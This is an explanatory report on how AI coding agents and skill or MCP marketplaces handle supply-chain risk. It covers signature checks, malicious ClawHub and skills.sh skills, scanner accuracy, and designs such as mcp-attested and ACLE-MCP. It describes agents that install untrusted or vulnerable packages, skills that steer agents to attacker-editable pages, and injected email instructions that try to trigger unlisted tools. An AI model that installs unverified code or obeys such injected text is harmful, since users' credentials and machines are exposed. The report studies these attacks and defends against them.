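Assistants opened a signal in 0.6% of the trials that had one, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.2%. All nine of these positive trials came from Sonnet, which opened a signal in about 3% of its 288 trials that had one. Qwen ran 1,200 of the experiment's 1,920 trials and typically finished in two turns, so it hardly looked around. Most of the positive trials also involved one project, faasm, which lacks the usual Python installation files. Sonnet may have come across the signals there while working out how to install the project.

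### What the trials cost

Shan recorded the cost of every trial, including those in a smaller supplement with three more capable models:

| Model | Cost per trial | Trials | Positive trials | Spending per positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | $0, excluding electricity | 1,200 | 0 | Undefined |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.014 | 360 | 0 | Undefined |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | $0.048 | 72 | 1 | $3.45 |
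| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | $0.068 | 72 | 0 | Undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.103 | 360 | 9 | $4.11 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | $1.00 | 50 | 0 | Undefined |

Shan concludes that "price did not buy verification". That is true of these trials, but they don't show that Fable checks less than Sonnet. The supplement used only the control and the copy with all four signals, and Sonnet also scored zero in 108 trials on those two. Fable completed only 50 of its 72 trials before the study reached its $100 spending limit, and Fable's true rate of checking could be as high as 7%.

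The $4.11 is Sonnet's total bill divided by nine. That is roughly the cost of running installations until the model happens to open a signal, not the price of a signature check. Shan advises budgeting for a verification step on every installation instead of paying for a better model in the hope that it will check.

### How far the result carries over to agent tools

The assistants were installing research software from a folder the user had given them. Someone adding an MCP server would more often name a package and have the installer fetch it from a registry. An assistant might reasonably assume that a user who hands over a folder already trusts it.

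The signatures also covered an archive of the source code, but the task was to install from the folder. Checking a signature would have been useful only if the assistant had then installed from the archive or compared it with the folder. And assistants have little reason to expect such signals in research software. In an earlier sample of 30 projects, Shan found two with signed releases, one with an attestation and none with an SBOM.

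The containers had no network access, and installation failed in 1,214 of the 1,779 trials that ran an installation command, mostly because dependencies were unavailable. The lack of network access might have made some checks hard to complete, but it doesn't explain why no assistant attempted one. The trials ran from 30 August to 3 September 2026, and vendors change their hosted models, so the rates may already be out of date. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply.

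Related evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond research software. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave seven models projects with unsafe installation instructions. The models were good at spotting misspelled package names, but most installed from untrusted sources, and none refused to install a package version with a known vulnerability. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers whose code reported back from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and later from a few dozen other installations. Their records showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved.

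### Whether telling the model to verify would help

Shan used one fixed prompt for each host and did not test the effect of instructing the assistant to verify before installing. Other studies suggest that such an instruction would help, but only with the checks it specifies.

In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, OpenAI's Codex models never caught a hidden reference to an untrusted package source when given no security advice. With the most specific advice about sources, they caught it 93% of the time but still never detected a vulnerable version. An instruction about versions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals from 2 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. The models evidently had the knowledge but didn't apply it until prompted. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports a similar result in code audits, where models ignored a printed line of source code that contradicted a false note until the prompt told them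 to check.

People can put such instructions in a context file, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 of these files with 6,541 code changes made by agents. Agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never. A company that relies on "verify signatures before installing" would have to test whether its own agent follows that instruction.

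### The case for the host or installer

Software outside the model can run the same check every time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends running it after the agent proposes an installation and before the install command executes. Bagmar and Saraf built such a check, and it blocked 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried. They had designed it for those scenarios, so the result shows that the approach is feasible but not how well it would work against new attacks.

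The best combination of model and host also caught 10 of the 11, but models were much less consistent. On an identical project, Claude Opus 4.8 detected one untrusted source in 10 of 10 runs under Claude Code and in 9 of 30 under GitHub's Copilot. With a different source and model, detection was better under Copilot. A user who relies on the model's judgement would need to retest each pairing of model and host after every update.

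Choosing a rule is difficult. *package security defenses for ai agents* (2026) argues that coding platforms should require provenance by default and flag or block packages without it. Blocking packages without an attestation would have excluded 29 of the 30 research projects in Shan's earlier sample.

pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a milder rule, under which the JavaScript installer can refuse a new version whose trust evidence is weaker than that of earlier releases. This would catch an attacker who publishes without the project's usual build record, but it would have let the malicious TanStack versions through, because their records were as strong as those of earlier releases. Legitimate projects also fail the test. Another installer, aube, has 12 built-in exceptions, and its *Trust policy downgrades* warns users not to treat an exception as proof that a package is safe.

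By default, pnpm also waits a day before it installs a new release, which would have kept out the malicious dForge release that was the latest version for about 36 minutes. A host can enforce the opposite rule just as reliably. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a check that stops coding agents from declaring outdated packages and tells them to use the latest release. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, they corrected 93% and 96% of such cases, respectively. During those 36 minutes, however, the check would have directed an agent to the malicious dForge release.

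Even an enforced check depends partly on the model's cooperation. DeepSeek's host passed on YUL's messages without identifying their source, so DeepSeek sometimes suspected a prompt injection. Opus's host labelled the messages and instructed the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus did not raise that suspicion.

### What the model can add

A fixed check has little information about what the user wants. Bagmar and Saraf's check failed in the scenario where an error message recommended installing a real but unrelated package. The check let the package through because it existed and had no obvious defect. Every model refused to install it because nothing else in the project called for it.

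A model could also help identify the expected publisher, for example by reading in Postmark's documentation that its official package carries ActiveCampaign's name. But it should not take that answer from the package it is checking. In Shan's copies, the list of accepted keys was in the same repository as the signature, so an attacker who controlled the repository could have replaced both.

A model and ordinary code can share the work of checking a package. In *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026), a model writes short tests that call the functions a program uses, while ordinary code runs them in a sandbox, looks for suspicious behaviour and decides whether the program may start. The system identified malicious behaviour in all four real attacks tested and cleared all 100 harmless packages. One of those four verdicts rested on three network addresses, two of which belonged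 to the sandbox. Without those two, the system's rules would have rated the package "suspicious" instead of "malicious". The system also cleared a compromised LiteLLM release for a program that never called the affected part, but that verdict would no longer apply if the program began to use that part.

Many developers also involve a person. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, but only 20% log or audit what their agents do. Someone who approves an installation without a log or a check result must rely mostly on the agent's own account.

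## Skill marketplaces: review, scanning and popularity

A marketplace can check a skill once for everyone who later installs it. ClawHub, the public skill marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, had almost no checks at the beginning of 2026, and attackers published hundreds of malicious skills there within weeks. ClawHub then added automatic scanning, and researchers have since tested how well the scanners work.

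### How many skills were malicious in early 2026

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and reported that 341 (12%) were malicious. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, or just under 8%. Other security companies got quite different results. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills out of 3,984 (1.9%). Bitdefender's figure was about 17% of the skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

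These companies all sell security products, so they benefit from alarming numbers. They also counted differently. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report on the same 76 cases that Snyk describes, says the team had no time to review every flagged skill by hand, so 76 is a minimum. Koi also reports validating every finding, but 335 of its first 341 used nearly identical tactics, which probably made them quick to confirm. Even by the lowest count, about one skill in fifty was malicious.

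Snyk's page also gives a much larger figure of 1,467 skills, or 37%, with "any security issue". That count can include skills that aren't malicious, such as one that handles a password carelessly even though its author meant no harm.

A marketplace can have a high share of malicious listings without posing a high risk to users, because copies that nobody installs do no harm. A script can publish hundreds of copies quickly, and one of the twelve accounts had published 677 of the 1,184 skills. A single malicious skill could still do a great deal of harm if it were popular.

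According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file, which contains the skill's instructions, and an account more than a week old. ClawHub did not tie accounts to verified identities, so users could not tell the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

### The scanning that ClawHub added

In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub packs each skill's files into an archive, computes the archive's hash, and uses VirusTotal's existing result if there is one for that hash. Otherwise it uploads the archive, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they do.

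Skills can go live on ClawHub without anyone reading them. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the scan verdict is "benign", adds a warning but leaves the skill available if it is "suspicious", and blocks downloads if it is "malicious". It repeats the scan every day.

OpenClaw told users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and acknowledged that instructions in ordinary English can lead an agent to do something harmful without triggering a virus signature. Scanning a skill could also miss malware hosted elsewhere. In most of the malicious skills from January that Koi found, the documentation included instructions to install a "prerequisite" from another website, which hosted the malware.

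ClawHub now shows results from pattern rules, VirusTotal and ClawScan, its own review. ClawScan reviews a skill's instructions, metadata and installation steps, but it "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes", according to the listing for *mcp-registry*. The summary on that listing describes the skill as apparently safe for its purpose, although VirusTotal's result was still pending, so a user could read a favourable summary before all the checks had finished.

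### How the main kinds of scanner work

A malware scanner at least looks for signs of deception, which a readiness score does not. Suppose a skill is described as a video summariser but also contains a script that uploads the user's saved passwords. The main kinds of scanner would look for such a script in different ways.

A pattern scanner searches the files for text that its developers have listed in advance, such as the name of the folder where a browser keeps passwords. It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it would also flag a genuine password manager and could miss password-stealing code written in an unusual way. A hash lookup is narrower still, because it recognises only files that someone has already analysed.

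A scanner based on a language model checks whether the instructions and code look harmful. It can detect a plain request to send a folder to a stranger, even when no rule covers the wording. But its results can vary between runs, and an attacker can write text intended to mislead it.

A third kind of check compares the code with the description. Access to saved passwords is normal in a password manager but suspicious in a video summariser. Of the three, this check comes closest to testing whether the description is honest, but it works poorly when the description is vague or offers a plausible excuse for the access.

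The comparison can also include the repository a skill comes from. *Context Matters* (2026), an analysis of 238,180 skills, found that including it removes many false alarms.

### Detection and false alarm rates

The best independent measurements come from *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study from Monash University. It compared the results of ClawHub's scanners with the judgement of two people experienced in software security. These reviewers labelled 180 skills separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settled their disagreements. They judged that 69 skills raised a concern that deserved human review and that the other 111 did not.

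Xiong and Zhang weighted these results to represent a pool of 276 skills:

| Scanner | Concerning skills that it flagged | Acceptable skills that it flagged | Flags that the reviewers agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Pattern rules and other static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

Of the three scanners, the one based on a language model found the most concerns but also raised the most false alarms. The reviewers found a concern in about 24% of the skills that none of the scanners flagged.

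The reviewers' concerns included risks to privacy and money in skills that may have had honest authors, so these figures are not detection rates for malware. The pool also contained only skills whose files in June exactly matched an archive from March, which excluded skills that had changed in between and may be riskier.

The rates still give a rough idea of how much a clean scan lowers the chance that a skill is malicious. Suppose that 20 in 1,000 skills are malicious, close to Snyk's figure, and that the scanners perform as well on malicious skills as they did on concerning ones. The language model would flag about 196 of the 1,000 skills, including 12 malicious ones. A skill that it passed would have about a 1% chance of being malicious, down from 2%. For the other two scanners, the chance would fall only to about 1.7% or 1.8%. If malware is easier to spot than the reviewers' other concerns,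 a clean scan would lower the chance further.

The scanners are hard to combine because they rarely agree on which skills to flag. Of the 61,990 skills that Xiong and Zhang found with results from all three, at least one scanner flagged 24,148 (39%), but all three flagged only 446. Blocking every skill flagged by any scanner would remove more than a third of a marketplace's catalogue, while blocking only those flagged by all three would remove less than 1%. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) found similar disagreement in 67,453 skills, of which all three scanners flagged 0.69%.

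Most flags were also mild. The language model labelled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious". Under rules OpenClaw announced in February, a suspicious skill gets a warning and stays available. Users who see a warning on every third skill may well start ignoring the warnings.

Flag rates also vary a lot between studies. *Context Matters* reports that VirusTotal flagged 36% of ClawHub's skills, while Xiong and Zhang's figures for June imply about 8%. The skills and the scanners may both have changed between the two studies. Neither rate should be read as an estimate of the share of skills that are malicious.

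### What scanning catches cheaply

Even a weak scanner can be worth running, because it costs little and attackers reuse their work. Koi reported 335 similar skills, and once someone had recognised the tactics behind them, a simple rule could have found most of the others. According to TechInformed, VirusTotal said it had detected "hundreds" of actively malicious OpenClaw skills within days.

Koc's data suggest that antivirus checks are particularly useful for the worst cases. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills (73%) that ClawHub ultimately classified as malicious. SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for risky instructions, flagged only 14 of them, although it flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub classified as suspicious. But ClawHub's verdicts were automatic too, so these figures measure agreement between programs and don't show what share of real malware either scanner would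 catch.

Scanning also helps human reviewers decide which skills to read first. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a detector that selects the five passages of a skill that receive the most attention from a language model, then uses another model to evaluate them. It flagged 101 of 30,228 skills on ClawHub, and the researchers confirmed 48 as malicious. Reviewers would therefore find about one malicious skill for every two flagged skills they read, whereas they would have to read about 630 skills chosen at random to find one of those 48.

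The researchers set the detector to flag a skill only when it was very confident, so it probably missed other malicious skills. Some of the flagged skills that they did not confirm as malicious may be security-testing tools, which are designed to carry out attacks and can be hard to classify. The result is good evidence for using a scanner to point people to suspicious skills, but weaker evidence for letting it approve skills alone.

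### Why a clean scan can't rule out later harm

A scan examines only the files that exist when it runs. Koi found two skills for prediction markets that worked as advertised but had a command hidden in otherwise ordinary code. The command ran when the user searched for a market. Someone who read all the code carefully could have found it, but a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it, as would a test that installed the skill and never searched.

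Running a skill in a sandbox generally has the same limit. A program can behave differently depending on the date, the machine or the user's request, and a test covers only the conditions the tester tried. Reading the code partly avoids this problem, but computer scientists have proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. Any scanner that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs.

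Even a perfect scan can't detect harmful content that isn't yet in the files. The security company AIR, which also reported Plugin4Shell, demonstrated this with its own skill, brand-landingpage. Every scanner AIR tried marked it safe, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that the skill had no malicious code but sent agents to an outside web page, which AIR could rewrite after the scan. The scanners may have been right about the files, but the agent then followed instructions that no scanner had checked.

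AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement, and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR had made the skill harmless, except that it collected the user's email address. The 26,000 figure is AIR's own count, and AIR has the same commercial interest here as it had with Plugin4Shell.

ClawHub's daily scans could catch a change to a skill's own files within about a day. They would be much less useful when someone edits a page the skill links to, because the skill's files stay the same. A marketplace could refuse skills that take instructions from outside pages, but many legitimate skills link to online documentation. Limiting the addresses a skill may contact would help only if the attacker's page wasn't among the allowed addresses.

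### Download counts as evidence

Many users who can't judge a skill's code look at how many other people have installed it. On ClawHub, this is weak evidence. Xiong and Zhang found that the median skill had 515 downloads by June, so several hundred downloads were common. Yet 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so most had no visible sign that anyone had examined them.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether downloads predicted that a skill would still be on ClawHub a few weeks later. Skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads in one set from March, but more in the full set from June. Among the older skills in the June set, after adjusting for age, a one-standard-deviation increase in downloads (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with roughly half the odds of remaining listed. Skills also disappear for innocent reasons, so these results don't show whether downloads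 predict malicious behavior. But because the relationship changed direction between groups, download counts are a poor basis for an admission rule.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that the people behind the early campaign on ClawHub also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

### The cloned skills with 1.7 million installs

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a case on skills.sh, a marketplace run by the web hosting company Vercel. Someone had copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a name that closely resembled the original. The copies were harmless at first:

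| Date | The skills' own files | What the marketplace showed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Exact copies of the genuine skills | First installs, with 2,264 for one skill |
| 6 July | Still clean, though the attacker had added malicious code elsewhere in the repository | The same listings |
| 11 July | Malicious setup instructions added | Eighth place on the list of trending skills |
| 1 August | Still malicious | More than 1.7 million installs across the family |

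A scan of the skills' files between 5 and 10 July would have correctly found nothing malicious. When the files changed, the listings kept their names and install counts. One of the skills already had 2,264 installs three days after the attacker created the repository. Automated installs or deliberate inflation could explain that count, but Zenity Labs does not establish that either occurred.

Zenity Labs calculated the 1.7 million downloads in the headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* by adding together the counters of several skills. The total is not a count of victims, because one user could have installed the whole family. Several of the skills had counters near 300,000. If people usually installed them together, the total represents about 300,000 installations of the family, and some of those may have been repeats or made by bots.

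Installing a skill also didn't necessarily trigger the theft, because the malicious command was in a separate setup guide that an agent was supposed to open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs recommends treating a machine as compromised if the malicious code ran, and otherwise investigating the installation as an exposure. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data, but in its tests the skills fetched working malware and collected credentials.

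The same attacker was much less successful on PyPI, where defenders spotted one malicious package in under two hours and a second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. This difference is probably the best evidence for scanning in this case. PyPI is an older registry that several organisations monitor continuously, and skill marketplaces could get similar attention. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them, but copies remained on users' machines.

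Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings. Alongside the research, it launched AI Total, a free service that runs skills in a contained environment (Zenity, 2026). Running a skill can expose malware that its own files don't contain. But if AI Total had tested the Paperclip skills before 11 July, it would probably have found nothing wrong with their instructions.

TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks. A scanner will find nothing malicious in an empty package, and the listing can age before an attacker adds harmful code.

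### A malicious copy inside Cursor's marketplace

In these cases the attacker controlled the skill. On 29 October 2026, an attacker instead tampered with a marketplace's copy of a genuine product, Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The marketplace distributes extensions, or add-ons, for Cursor's editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, explains that the attacker used a stolen credential to put malicious copies of the extension in the cache from which Cursor served downloads. The malicious copies were never in Open VSX, the registry that supplies the marketplace.

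So neither Anthropic's reputation nor the extension's popularity could protect users. A scan of the original at Open VSX would correctly have found nothing malicious. As with Plugin4Shell, users could receive code that differed from the code at the trusted source. Comparing hashes would have revealed the difference, as long as the attacker could not also change the recorded hash.

The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions and might have received one. The number who suffered serious harm may be much lower. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension tried to open remote access to the machine, but errors in its code made this fail unless the user had started Cursor with administrator privileges. It still sent details about the machine and its user to the attacker.

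The first notice, from the day of the attack, listed only version 2.1.313. The November account also listed version 2.1.312, so anyone who relied on the version number in the first notice could have missed an affected copy.

### Listings that a new owner can take over

A listing can also pass to someone else without any theft. AIR reported 925 skills that were open to takeover, meaning a stranger could gain control of content users already relied on. *Context Matters* independently found the same kind of weakness, in 121 skills according to secondary accounts. Both figures count vulnerable skills, whether or not anyone took them over.

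Remote MCP servers have a similar problem. In an October 2026 article for The Hacker News, the security company OX reduced 15,465 listings from five registries to 5,095 distinct host addresses. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive the requests of every agent still set up to call the old server.

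OX also found that about 23 of the addresses (0.45%) used consumer tunnelling services, which suggests that the servers ran on personal computers. It found that 15.6% led to machines outside the United States. A company with rules about where its data may go would want to know both facts, though neither is evidence of dishonesty.

OX, which sells security products, claims that MCP marketplaces have no review. That is too broad, since Docker reviews updates to the servers in its own catalogue. OX also argues that a marketplace that scans only a remote server's published code can't tell whether the operator runs that code, which is harder to dispute.

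## Servers run by others: signed admission and hardware attestation

Scanners, lock files and reviewers all need a copy of the code, which the user of a remote MCP server doesn't have. Designers have tried two alternatives. In one, a party the user trusts signs a statement about the server. In the other, a chip in the operator's machine signs evidence of the code the machine loaded.

### One credential for 3,243 applications

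Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also runs many of them. A developer submits source code, and Smithery builds it and runs it on machines from the cloud company Fly.io. Users of such a server depend on the developer, Smithery, and Fly.io.

In June 2025 GitGuardian, a security company, found a flaw in Smithery's build system that exposed one of Smithery's credentials. The build system used the credential to store program images, but it also gave control over 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and the rest parts of Smithery's own service. Anyone with the credential could have run commands on any of the hosted servers.

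GitGuardian recorded the traffic reaching one server and found a Brave Search key that a client had sent. An intruder could have done the same on the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers. GitGuardian says most MCP servers rely on long-lived keys like this one, which a thief can use until someone replaces them.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, reports none either, but seems to rely on GitGuardian's account. GitGuardian doesn't explain how anyone looked for misuse, so the lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

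An intruder could have changed what an honest developer's server did without changing its publisher, source code, tool list or web address. A user who checked all four would have found nothing wrong.

### The signed document in mcp-attested

Metere designed mcp-attested for Enclawed, a security-focused program for running agents. The aim was to let an agent use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving it every tool they offer. The design relies on ordinary signed statements, not on hardware, despite its name.

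A participating server publishes a short document at a fixed address on its own site. The document gives the server's identity, publisher and version, and a clearance level for the sensitivity of the data it may handle. It also names the signing key and includes a signature over the other fields. The signer can add a list of web addresses where the document is valid.

The clearance levels are ranked, and the default ranking starts with public, internal, confidential and restricted. Hospitals and government agencies can use rankings with their own terms, because the software compares only the levels' positions.

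The host keeps its own list of trusted signers, with each signer's public key and the levels that signer may vouch for. A company could, for example, let a supplier vouch for "internal" servers but not for "restricted" ones. Enclawed's stricter edition locks this list at startup, so nobody can add a signer while the program is running.

Before it uses a server, the host fetches the document and makes eight checks:

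| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server | Someone reuses a document signed for another kind of software |
| 2. It names a signing key and has a signature | The document is unsigned |
| 3. The signer is on the host's list | A stranger signed it |
| 4. The signer's key has not expired | The key's end date has passed |
| 5. The signer may vouch for the stated level | A signer limited to "internal" vouches for "restricted" |
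| 6. The signature matches the content | Someone raised the level after signing |
| 7. The level is high enough for the task | An "internal" server is offered "restricted" data |
| 8. The server's address is on the document's list, if there is one | Another site presents a copy |

A server has to pass all eight checks, so a different order would change the reason for a refusal but not the decision. Metere nevertheless describes the order as relevant to security.

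None of the eight checks covers how the signer judged the server. The signer might have reviewed its code or only read a contract. The document has an optional field for how thoroughly the producer verified the server, but the checks don't use it.

The document also doesn't contain a hash of the server's code, so an intruder at Smithery could have altered a server without changing its document, and the server would still have passed. Metere lists a way to revoke signing keys as future work. For now, an operator who learns of a compromise has to remove the server or signer by hand.

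Enclawed's open edition makes the same checks but only warns when one fails, and the host can choose to connect anyway. The stricter edition refuses the connection.

### The closed list of permitted tools

Once a server is admitted, the agent can call only the tools on a closed list that the host stores for that server. On every call, the host repeats the admission check and then looks for the tool's exact name on the list. If the name is missing, the host refuses the call before sending anything, even if the server offers the tool and the model generates a call to it. The agent can't call a server that has no entry.

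The list of permitted tools is probably the most useful part of the design, because the host controls it and doesn't need to believe anything the server's operator claims. A prompt injection can't make the agent delete a mailbox if no permitted tool deletes mail. But the list contains only names, so an operator can change what a permitted tool does and keep its name. Metere therefore recommends monitoring after admission as a separate layer.

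The host also writes its decisions to an audit log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute the chain without detection, unless another party had a copy of a recent hash. Enclawed offers outside witnesses as an option.

Metere's list of logged events includes refused tool calls, with the tool's name, but omits permitted ones. An investigator would need another record to find out which emails an agent had drafted.

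Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a comparable design, which requires a verified identity and a minimum trust score before allowing access to tools. The design also compares each tool's definition with a stored copy.

### Gmail, where Google signs nothing

Google runs the Gmail server in Metere's main example and publishes no document of this kind. According to Metere, public MCP servers in general don't publish one either.

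Enclawed therefore supplies a substitute called a bridge, an extension signed with a key the host trusts. The bridge contains the address of Google's server and the list of permitted tools, including those for listing labels, searching email threads and creating drafts. The host accepts the bridge instead of a document from Google, skips the eight checks and logs the connection. If a malicious email leads the agent to request a tool that is not on the list, such as `delete_everything`, the host refuses.

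The bridge maker's signature shows who selected the address and the tools, but it adds no evidence about how Google's server behaves. To trust that server, the user still relies on the web certificate for Google's address and whatever confidence they have in Google. Google already stores the user's mail, so its server is easy to admit. A bridge to a stranger's server would limit the tools in the same way, but the user would still need a reason to trust the stranger.

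Metere wants MCP's maintainers to adopt a standard format for the document. The argument is persuasive but limited. An operator has little reason to publish a document that only one company's software reads, and a common format would make the signatures easier to check, but users would still have to decide which signers to trust.

### What Metere's tests establish

All 48 of Metere's automated tests passed. The host refused 31 hand-written disguised tool names and 12 hand-written invalid documents, and it accepted the two valid documents. A small language model then generated 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 forged documents. The host rejected them all and sent no network request for any refused call. Metere also ran the bridge against Google's live Gmail server, and the host allowed a listed tool and blocked an unlisted one.

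The large numbers add less than they might seem to. The host looks for an exact match, so any name that isn't on the list fails. The model had no trusted signing key, so it couldn't produce a valid signature without breaking the cryptography. Metere makes both points and says the result doesn't depend on the model's quality.

The hand-written attacks were more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version of the host, which didn't check whether a document belonged to the address it came from. Metere added the eighth check in response. It works only if the signer included a list of addresses, which the format recommends but doesn't require.

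These tests measure whether the host applies its own rules, not whether admitted servers are honest. Metere acknowledges that the design "does not by itself stop a malicious admitted server from misbehaving" within its permitted tools. A remote version of postmark-mcp could have misbehaved in this way, because users could not have sent email through it without permitting its sending tool.

### How remote attestation works

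Remote attestation provides evidence about the code itself. In *RFC 9334*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the roles involved. For a hypothetical weather server, they could look like this:

| Role | Who has it in this example | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The machine that runs the weather server | Signed evidence of what it loaded |
| Endorser | The maker of the machine's processor | A certificate for the processor's signing key |
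| Reference value provider | An auditor who has reviewed the server's code | The measurement to expect |
| Verifier | A checking service that the user's company chooses | A judgement on whether the evidence is acceptable |
| Relying party | The host | The decision whether to call the server |

Many systems use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the machine's other software, including software the operator controls. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether builds for TEEs are reproducible, gives Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as examples.

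When the server starts, the hardware measures the code by computing a hash of it. The verifier can send a fresh random number, which the hardware signs together with the measurement, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that AMD's processors sign the report with a key unique to the chip and its firmware version. A key for the processor family certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the family's key. The verifier then compares the measurement with the reference value.

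How much a match proves depends on where the reference value came from. If only the operator supplies it, the user learns that the operator is running the program it named. If an auditor has reviewed the source code, built it and obtained the same hash, the user learns that the machine loaded the reviewed program. The auditor's check is easiest with reproducible builds, which many projects don't have.

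The measurement also has to cover the MCP server itself. Birkholz and colleagues describe a machine in which a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader (which starts the operating system), and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. This evidence doesn't cover applications, so an operator could replace the MCP server without changing the evidence unless the operating system also measured the server.

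A startup measurement can also miss later changes. Intel's TDX lets software update four of its five stored measurements while running, but this helps only if something records the relevant change. In the Smithery case, the exposed credential allowed commands on servers that were already running. If the measured software had accepted such commands, an intruder could have used them without changing the startup measurement.

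### ACLE-MCP: a new check before a risky call

*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes to a server between the time it is checked and the time it is used. Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account or service. OAuth can establish that an agent may update a support ticket, but not that the program which later receives the update is the one the user meant to trust. After the check, the operator could have gone back to a vulnerable version or routed the request through another company.

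Under ACLE-MCP, a risky call needs a short-lived permit, which Ding and colleagues call a lease. For the support ticket, the process would run as follows:

1. The host sets the limits of the call, such as which ticket the agent may change, which values it may enter and which outside services may take part.
2. A verifier checks evidence from the program that is expected to handle the call, and signs a result with an expiry time.
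3. A separate service combines that result with the OAuth permission and the host's limits, and issues the lease.
4. A gate in front of the tool checks the OAuth token, the lease and proof that the sender holds the right key. It also checks that the program matches the one in the lease, that the evidence is recent enough, that nobody is improperly reusing the lease and that the request is within its limits.
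5. The tool runs only if every check succeeds. For some high-impact actions, the gate also requires a signed receipt.

Low-risk calls can use OAuth alone, if both the host's and the operator's rules allow it.

The threat model assumes that an attacker may control the server program, its settings or a service between the server and the user. It also assumes that the host's rules, the verifier, the lease issuer and the gate are trustworthy, and that no request can bypass the gate, which the operator or its hosting platform controls.

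This last assumption limits the design's protection against dishonest operators. The design suits a user who trusts a company but worries that someone might tamper with its servers, as could have happened at Smithery. A dishonest operator could weaken the gate or route calls around it. Ding and colleagues mention that the gate could itself run in protected hardware. That would help if users could verify the gate and if the tool's data could be reached only through it.

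### What the ACLE-MCP experiments measured

Ding and colleagues first compared the full design, ACLE-MCP, with four simpler ones, using four kinds of legitimate task and six kinds of misuse. Every design allowed all the legitimate tasks. Neither OAuth alone nor OAuth with a single attestation at connection blocked any of the misuse. The other two simpler designs limited what each call could do, without attestation. One blocked four kinds of misuse and the other blocked five, while ACLE-MCP blocked all six.

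This comparison is weak evidence for attestation in particular. The misuse consisted of things like calling the wrong tool or running steps in the wrong order, which a check of the server's code isn't designed to detect. A second experiment is more relevant. It removed one part of the design at a time and ran 190 attacks against each version:

| Part removed | Attacks blocked | What got through |
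|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | Nothing |
| Attestation and the match with the expected program | 160 | Compromised, substituted or mismatched programs |
| The limit on the evidence's age | 170 | Programs that changed after the check, and reused old results |
| Proof of the sender's key | 170 | Copied tokens and leases |
| Limits on outside services | 160 | Undeclared intermediaries and requests to internal cloud services |
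| Receipts | 150 | Missing or forged receipts |

Each part stopped attacks that the others missed. But the 190 attacks were ten runs each of 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves. The table shows that the parts work as intended, but it can't show how often real attackers would get past all of them.

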